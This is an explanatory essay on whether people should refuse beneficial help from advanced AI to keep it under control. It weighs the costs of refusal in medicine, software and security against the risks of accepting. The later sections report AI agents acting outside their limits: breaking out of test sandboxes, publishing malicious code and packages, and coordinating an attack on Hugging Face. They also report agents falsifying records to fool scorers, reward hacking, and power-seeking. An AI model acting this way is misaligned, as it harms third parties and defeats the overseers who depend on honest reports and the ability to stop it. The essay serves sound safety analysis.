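# Whether to refuse beneficial help from advanced AI in order to keep it under control

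## The choice between AI's help and human control

Whether people should refuse beneficial help from an advanced AI in order to keep it under control is a question for both AI safety and AI governance. In a hypothetical case, a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and an AI whose goals nobody can verify offers a treatment that human researchers would need two more years to find. If people refuse the offer, patients go without the treatment for those two years. If they accept, they rely on a system that may have goals other than helping them.

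An advanced AI is one that matches or exceeds human experts at much of the work it does for people, so they cannot easily judge its output. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which he said often outpaced him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. In computer security, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

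The evidence is more mixed in biology, which is closer to the treatment case. Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of how new its own ideas were. On that evidence, an AI that can produce a finished cure still seems some way off. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises a broader doubt about whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

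### What counts as help

Help means anything of value that an AI provides. It may be an answer, such as an explanation of someone's blood test results. It may be an action the AI takes for someone, such as booking a train ticket. It may also be a decision the AI makes in someone's place, as when a firm lets a program choose which job applicants to interview and no manager looks at the others.

In the treatment case, an AI that supplies the recipe for the drug is giving people an answer. If it also ran the factory that made the drug, it would be acting for them, and if it chose which patients got the first doses, it would be deciding for them. Each step leaves people less room to intervene. They can read a recipe and reject it, but an action has usually happened by the time anyone reviews it, and people may never learn of a decision that an AI made in their place. Transferring authority over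 such decisions to AI systems is known as a handover, and whether people should ever make one is a separate dispute.

### Control and how people lose it

Control consists of two abilities: people can correct, stop or replace an AI system, and they can steer the outcomes they care about. Loss of control means losing either ability.

Official definitions of loss of control mostly focus on the AI system itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents the two definitions together. The two are similar,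 but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which surveyed the wider literature, found the definitions there too varied to produce a common one.

The concern with outcomes comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. Their complaint is that people who write about losing control rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving out goals that would come about anyway (nobody controls the sunrise). On their account, anyone in control needs four things:

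- the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change;
- a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics;
- sufficient agreement between their own goals and those of the people and systems working for them.

An AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. Courts that have to sift through large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence become less able to find out what happened. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, which handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got much worse on unusual cases, and the company had to start hiring again. At Starbucks in South Korea, an AI tool reportedly produced a slogan for a "Tank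 Day" promotion that fell on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. The slogan reached the public despite a four-stage approval process involving seven people. Some of them signed off without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval.

This definition is so broad that it covers both Klarna's trouble with awkward complaints and a future in which no government can switch off a hostile AI. Chin and colleagues deal with this breadth by asking who has lost control and at what level. They point out that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat after losing four of its watertight compartments, but the iceberg opened five. For someone deciding whether to accept an AI's help, the most important question is whether people could regain the control they lost. Klarna could hire staff again, but in the extreme scenarios that the paper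 considers, humanity might be unable to recover control.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals in conflict with those of the people it should serve. Misalignment is a common route to loss of control, but either can occur without the other. Operators who can switch off a misaligned system whenever they like still control it. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, warns that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In the treatment case, nobody knows whether the AI is misaligned or whether anyone could stop it later.

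### Why nobody can read off an AI's goals

In some older kinds of AI, people wrote the rules by hand, and an engineer could look them up. Today's leading systems learn from data. Developers choose the data and a training procedure that favours some outputs over others, and the result is an enormous collection of numbers, with no line where a goal is written down. Knowing how they trained the system does not tell developers what it came to aim at. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September 2026 essay that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

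Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and developers can read that text for warning signs. This kind of monitoring may be getting harder. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) describes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning in internal computations that leave no readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist defended the design and said the company was trying to keep the written reasoning usable for monitoring.

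People can't infer an AI's goal from its good behaviour either, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that aimed to cure patients would offer a treatment that worked, and so would one that aimed to win people's trust and exploit it later. An observer would see no difference between them until the second AI exploited that trust.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that evaluators encountered this problem in September 2025. The model recognised many test scenarios as tests and then behaved unusually well. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to accompany this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic suspected a harmless mechanism,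 in which noticing a test makes ethical principles more prominent in the model's reasoning, but could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

A year later, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a system. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than recent earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world conduct harder to predict. The drop may reflect both better conduct and better recognition of tests, and the percentages don't show how much each contributed.

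### Checking the output and checking the AI

Verification means confirming, without relying on the AI's word, that its output or the AI itself is what it appears to be. People can sometimes verify an output without knowing anything about the goals of the system that produced it. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians and programmers had run it through several independent proof checkers within a day. They used an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere, and they did not need to judge whether Claude was trustworthy.

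Even a check this strict covers only what it is applied to. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with a Lean version. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page paper was correct, but that it was so dense they had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then showed that the Lean version does not match the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, so the mismatch probably matters little, but the Lean check did not guarantee that the paper was correct.

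Medicine has nothing like Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A clinical trial could show that the AI's treatment works in the patients who take it, for as long as the trial lasts, but not why the AI offered it.

### Building, releasing and using

"Refusing AI" can mean refusing to build a system, refusing to release it to the public, or refusing to use it once it exists. Arguments for one are often taken as arguments for all three. Anthropic did some of each in November 2026. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which is a temporary refusal to build. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical account of the same announcement, adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also restricted the use of existing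 systems by imposing a 14-day wait before a new model that is more capable than its predecessors may help with research on later ones, with an exemption for safety work.

Companies can also use a model without releasing it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had neither named nor released, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. A week earlier, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to restrict their use of proprietary models by no longer testing advanced problems on them. Release can also be partial, as with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers.

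Each refusal removes a different danger. If a company declines to build a system, that system can neither help nor harm anyone, though a competitor may build a similar one. Keeping a finished system from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the company's own staff are still exposed to whatever it does on their machines. A hospital that declines to use the system protects itself from bad advice but can't stop other hospitals from using it. The treatment case is about use, because the AI already exists and has offered the treatment. Even a person who thinks nobody should have built it must still decide what to do with the treatment.

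### Three responses, and the order of the decision

Strict refusal is the position that people should take no help from an advanced AI until they can verify its goals. In the treatment case, they would decline the offer and continue their own research.

Conditional acceptance is the position that people may accept an AI's help when they can check, limit or undo it. For example, they might test a treatment the AI proposes in trials that it has no part in running.

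Staged trust is the position that people should give an AI more to do, step by step, as evidence accumulates that it is trustworthy, and less when new evidence casts doubt on that. The AI might begin by suggesting compounds for researchers to test and later help plan the trials, then go back to only suggesting compounds if its reports proved unreliable.

Before choosing among these responses, people have to estimate how much harm refusal would do, which depends heavily on how soon they could get the same benefit without the AI. If human researchers were two weeks away from the treatment instead of two years, refusing would do far less harm. People also have to estimate the risk of accepting, which stopped being purely hypothetical when OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. Then they have to weigh the two against each other, although the harm from refusing is a fairly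 predictable number of deaths and the risk of accepting is a small or unknown chance of something much worse.

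## What refusing the help costs

People who refuse an AI's help lose the difference between what they would have with it and what they would have without it. They would usually still have something without it, because human researchers would carry on, a weaker AI might supply part of the answer, and someone else might make the same discovery later.

In the treatment case, the disease kills 100,000 people a year, so a treatment that always worked would save five million lives over 50 years. Human researchers would have their own treatment after two years, and it would save 4.8 million of the same people. The AI's help therefore makes a difference to the other 200,000, who would die during those two years without it.

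Even that figure assumes that the treatment certainly works and reaches every patient at once. A more careful estimate is:

*expected lives lost by refusing = deaths per year × years gained × chance that the treatment works*

Suppose that doctors, wary of where the treatment came from, spend six months on extra checks. Patients would then get it 18 months sooner with the AI's help than without it, and refusing that help would lead to 150,000 additional deaths. If the treatment also has only an even chance of working, the expected number falls to 75,000. Now suppose that a weaker AI, which people already trust, could help the researchers finish in one year instead of two. The unverified AI would then be only six months ahead, and refusing its help would lead to an expected 25,000 additional deaths. Together, these changes reduce the original estimate by seven-eighths without anyone denying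 that the treatment is valuable.

### A discovery that someone may already have made

The two-year gap is given in the treatment case. In real research, people have to guess how long the gap is, and they may disagree even afterward, as they did over an enzyme system in September 2026.

Anthropic announced that Claude had found the system in bacteriophages. It involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Claude had noticed that the gene for one of these enzymes sat beside a repeating pattern of DNA similar to the one behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of the enzyme. About 950 AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, worked for 21 hours, picking out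 3,500 enzymes and narrowing them down to 20. Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

On those figures, refusing Claude's help would have delayed the finding by a few months at most. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said they had made what Anthropic called Claude's key contribution more than a year earlier, but had not yet published it. If he is right, refusing Claude's help would only have made everyone else wait for the Copenhagen group to publish the finding, and that wait could be short.

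The Copenhagen group is an imperfect example of people working without AI, because its members had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts and might have been slower without it. They had also told Claude about their key findings, and Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that the company used his work. If Anthropic had used it, part of the AI's apparent discovery would have come from the group's own work.

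No patient has benefited yet. The researchers don't know what the system does, and they haven't shown that it can edit genes. Even a useful discovery would still be far from becoming a treatment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on how society might cope with very rapid technological change, predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. An AI that saves months in the search for a molecule may bring the finished drug forward by much less if the trials take as long as before.

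### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to measure this gap between AI's output and what people receive, because programmers leave records at almost every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two groups' work over the next 30 weeks.

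The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents that take a task away and come back with proposed changes. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding the other two kinds of tool brought the increase to 140% and then 180%. The effect was much weaker further along the production process:

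| Stage of the work | Level with all three kinds of tool (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The figure for releases reflects only autocomplete and the agents that work alongside developers, since autonomous agents can't release software themselves.

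Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the changes, merge them and launch the product. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value below 1 means that both are necessary, so even unlimited code would produce only a limited increase in finished software. Users seem to have gained even less. The number of new apps rose moderately across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

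On these averages, a firm that refused only the autonomous agents but kept the older tools would make 2.4 times its original number of commits instead of 2.8 times, a loss of about a seventh. It would also lose a little over a quarter of its pull requests. The data do not show how many releases it would lose.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were getting busier. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for agents working alongside developers. A larger limitation is that the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and its only evidence of quality comes from signs such as ratings and downloads.

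Other estimates are lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, examined more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that code contributions rose by only 3.6%. The 3.6% figure seems to be an average across developers, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the change in people who took up a tool. This may explain part of the difference. An earlier randomised trial, which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive.

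The present figures may understate what a firm would lose by refusing AI help for several years. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer attributes the bottlenecks to ways of working that firms designed before AI. Firms could move staff from writing code to reviewing and releasing it, and better AI could take over some of those later steps. For now, though, a firm that used the 180% figure to estimate its lost output would greatly overestimate the loss.

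### Flaws that attackers can find too

In computer security, a defender who refuses AI's help may face an attacker who has accepted it, whereas a patient who refuses a new drug doesn't make the disease stronger.

In October 2026 so many serious software flaws came to light that some security specialists called the month "Black October". The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They could let an attacker take control of a website's server remotely. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two security groups found them with AI, one using OpenAI's models and the other, Google's Wiz, using its own models. Researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004 but had not managed to make one work.

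This is stronger evidence than the enzyme case that the benefit depended on AI. People knew roughly what to look for but failed to find it for 22 years, until more than one group succeeded with AI. That also meant defenders could not have relied on the flaws staying hidden. Criminals were already using AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* recounts a report that same month of a criminal whose AI agents had broken into more than 100 companies.

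Finding the PHP flaws also did some damage. The language's maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of a patch so that website owners could prepare. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* describes how a video demonstrating the flaw then got out by accident, and other people used AI to work out the attack. The details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline, and several European government websites went offline. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. A fair estimate of the benefit would weigh these attacks and outages against the harm criminals would have done if they had found the flaws first, which nobody can observe.

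Refusing the help may do less harm than the alarm over AI-discovered bugs suggested. In Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, specialists agreed that AI had given defenders less time to respond, since models can turn a flaw into a working attack in hours where an expert once needed weeks or months. But they disagreed about the consequences. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, said the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use.

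Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. Microsoft issued its largest-ever update that month, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of which its engineers or others had apparently found with Claude's help. Volunteers did much of the work on PHP, and the first patch left out older versions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he no longer thought every bug could be fixed, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*. As with ordinary software, AI has sped up one stage of the work, in this case finding flaws, and left people struggling with the next, repairing them. AI can help with repairs too, and an OpenAI initiative led the team that wrote the PHP fixes. A defender who refused all of this help would still face the flaws that attackers discover, but would have fewer people and tools to repair them.

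### An early warning about encryption

Anthropic's work on lattice-based cryptography offers a warning about a weakness that no attacker can use yet, and the value of that warning is harder to measure. This kind of encryption relies on hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because future quantum computers could break much of the encryption in use today.

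On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers based on the work of unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum method for solving some of the problems behind two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the method is faster than earlier ones only when the keys are far larger than those in real use, and it is dramatically slower at normal sizes. An independent panel of 21 cryptographers agreed that it poses no present threat. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations.

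Even so, Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. This information is most useful while people are still choosing what to install. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to the new methods for exchanging keys, and until 2035 to move the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. If they learned of a serious weakness only after 2035, they would have to replace the encryption again in all those systems.

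An earlier result shows how useful such a warning can be. HAWK, a candidate for a new digital-signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on it in 60 hours. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the improvement effectively halved the scheme's key strength, and HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. Human reviewers might eventually have found the same attack.

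People must weigh this benefit against the work of checking the results. In Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, Anthropic says that Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, while two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A warning can also do harm if people overreact to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the independent panel told organisations to keep moving to lattice-based encryption, because a quantum computer could break their existing systems with far less effort than the new attack requires.

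The value of the lattice result is still uncertain. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it could become practical. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told NPR that he was concerned future technology might exploit the weakness (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). If Anthropic had never looked for the weakness, someone else could still have found it, perhaps in secret.

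### Help against other dangers

Some people argue that society will need AI's help against much more than hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. New weapons could appear in quick succession, small groups could gain the means to seize power, and governments would have to settle unfamiliar questions, such as what rights digital beings should have.

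People would have to deal with all this while still thinking at human speed and working to official timetables. The paper gives the example of the past century happening ten times faster. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. To help people keep up, the paper recommends building AI tools now for negotiation, advice and working out what is true. On this view, a government that refused AI's help for fear of losing control of it could be too poorly advised to keep events under control.

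The strength of the argument depends on who else refuses. Most of the dangers involved come from AI speeding up research, so if every country refused to use AI for research, much of the need for AI's help would disappear. Some need would remain, because a natural pandemic could happen whatever anyone had decided about AI. A country that refused alone would still face new weapons that others developed with AI, and it would have fewer ways to respond.

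The help would also have to be sound, since an AI with hidden goals could give advice on an arms treaty that was worse than no advice. The paper doesn't assume that even a well-aligned AI could solve everything. Some dangers will arrive before such a system exists, and some remedies, including agreements to share power, will work only if people adopt them before then. In these cases, people would lose little by refusing an AI's help, because it would have come too late.

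### Promised benefits and postponed ones

People can overstate the loss from refusing help by treating a promised benefit as certain. When Anthropic announced the enzyme system, Dario Amodei wrote that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies soon fell, even though nobody knew what the enzymes did. If the AI in the treatment case had offered a compound with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a treatment, the expected loss from refusing would have been 20,000 lives instead of 200,000.

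Delaying a benefit is also different from losing it. If a company releases a useful program two years late, its customers miss two years of use and then get the program. In the treatment case, people who fall ill after the researchers finish get a treatment either way. But patients who die during the wait lose the benefit permanently, as would people who died of old age while a pause in AI development delayed treatments for ageing. A defender can also suffer a permanent loss if someone steals data before a patch arrives.

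Refusing a benefit only postpones it if someone eventually provides it. Suppose the researchers' funders hear that the AI has offered a treatment and close the human programme, and people then refuse the treatment. If restarting the research means a wait of ten years instead of two, a million people die because of the refusal. Funders should therefore keep the human programme going at least until people have decided whether to accept the treatment and trials have shown that it works.

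## What accepting the help risks

In the treatment case, accepting the AI's help could save as many as 200,000 lives. It could also lead to a loss of control in three ways. The treatment might do harm that nobody notices in time. The AI might need access to laboratories, money or computers to deliver the treatment, and then use that access for something else. Or people might come to rely on the AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

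In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during security tests, so we now have some evidence about hidden harm and misused access, but much less about dependence.

### Harm that nobody notices in time

An AI offers something that appears to work. People test it in the ways they know how, find nothing wrong and start using it widely. The harm appears later, when it is hard or impossible to undo.

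Suppose the trials of the AI's treatment follow patients for a year, but the drug damages the liver after five. Hundreds of thousands of people might have taken it by then. That would be a medical disaster, but people would still be in control because doctors could withdraw the drug. If the damage left patients needing a second drug that only the AI could make, people could no longer stop the AI without depriving those patients of it.

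A misaligned AI might plan this, but something similar could happen without a plan. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for passing tests, and some systems learn to pass in ways the developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI trained this way might find a drug that improves whatever the trial measures but otherwise does patients little good.

The closest real examples come from software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. To the maintainer,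 this would have looked like free help from volunteers. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. But AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Another attempt did succeed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry from which programmers download software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

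In both cases the harm was in code that an expert could read, and it would have taken effect quickly. A drug that does damage after five years would be much harder to catch.

### Access used for something else

Many kinds of help require people to give the AI something for an agreed task, such as a password, a budget or control of a machine. The AI could then use it for another purpose, perhaps to get further access, and may have far more than people gave it by the time anyone notices.

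An AI that only supplies the recipe for the drug needs very little access. If it also ran the factory, it would have access to supplier accounts, payment systems and equipment, and could order materials unrelated to the drug.

OpenAI's agents did something like this when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had given the agents limited access to an internal service so they could install the programs they needed, and they used that access to reach each other and the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the research organisation METR carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

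According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

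People were slow to notice. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the board they used for the attack.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect an AI to seek more access than its task requires. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the argument, known as instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire power and resources, because they would help it achieve that goal. An AI capable enough to disempower humanity would have a reason to do that too, since people could then no longer interfere with it.

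Sharadin objects that extreme power may serve a goal no better than a moderate amount, and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far superior to people, and that some goals, such as "maximize pleasure", always leave more to do, unlike "have fun tonight". Another objection is that an AI may have no overall goal, only a collection of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training could make power-seeking one of those habits, and that a very capable AI could probably plan anyway.

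These replies show that the danger is credible, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim no more than that. They accept that an AI with a limited goal might be less inclined to seek extreme power. An AI aiming only to make one drug would have less reason to take over a factory's computers than one aiming to eliminate disease everywhere, but both could offer the same treatment.

The Hugging Face attack fits the theory in one respect. Although the agents were only trying to pass a test, OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

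### Help that people can't stop using

People usually first use an AI alongside their existing methods. If the AI does better, they stop paying for the old methods, and the staff who knew how to do the work leave. Switching the AI off would then do serious harm, so people keep using it even when they have good reason to stop. This can happen without the AI attacking anyone or hiding anything.

Suppose the disease keeps changing, the AI redesigns the treatment every year, and the human research programme closes. Ten years later, investigators find signs that the AI is misaligned, but without its yearly redesign the disease would go back to killing 100,000 people a year. Preventing those deaths, which was the reason for accepting the AI's help, would now also be a reason not to switch it off.

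The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example of such reliance. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long records of what the agents had done. They could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and it missed some of the places where agents had altered their own records.

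Using AI to monitor AI may become normal. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher's view that agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. Anthropic also relies on AI for ordinary work. Its August risk report, as described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), says the company heavily uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data.

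People who rely heavily on AI may still be able to stop using it. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of raising the alarm, and Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of trouble. But these were tests, and pausing them deprived no patients or customers of anything. There is little evidence yet about whether an organisation could stop using an AI that its main work depended on. People across a society might also lose influence gradually, without any single moment when they failed to stop.

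### Cheating, confusion or hostility

None of the July incidents shows that an AI was plotting against humanity. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents were also trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on, and none of their work improved their scores.

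In July, Fortune (2026) reported an even milder account from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings make it difficult to call the attack an innocent mistake. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, and that many joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% took part. A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

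Confusion explains more of what happened at Anthropic. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

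Even so, the three models behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published the booby-trapped package | Suspected the truth, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
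| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three separate incidents.

AISI's tests also had faults. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible by legitimate means. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately.

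All three organisations had also removed protections that ordinary users' models have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls used in the production version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

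Developers have rated the risk from misalignment as low in their system cards, the safety assessments they publish with new models. In August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But according to the same report, the risks were rising.

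The innocent explanations are a good reason to doubt that present models are secretly working towards a takeover, but they are less reassuring about accepting help. An AI that cheats to pass a test could also cheat in a drug trial and harm patients without meaning to. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified parts of those records, all in small ways, while developing methods to deceive the scorer. If an AI falsified trial results, doctors might approve a treatment that didn't work.

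It is unknown how much worse the agents might have behaved. OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded that question and the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR has separately documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

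### Explanations written to satisfy the monitors

Investigators could reconstruct the July attack partly because the agents had written down their reasoning, but some newer models may not record theirs honestly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

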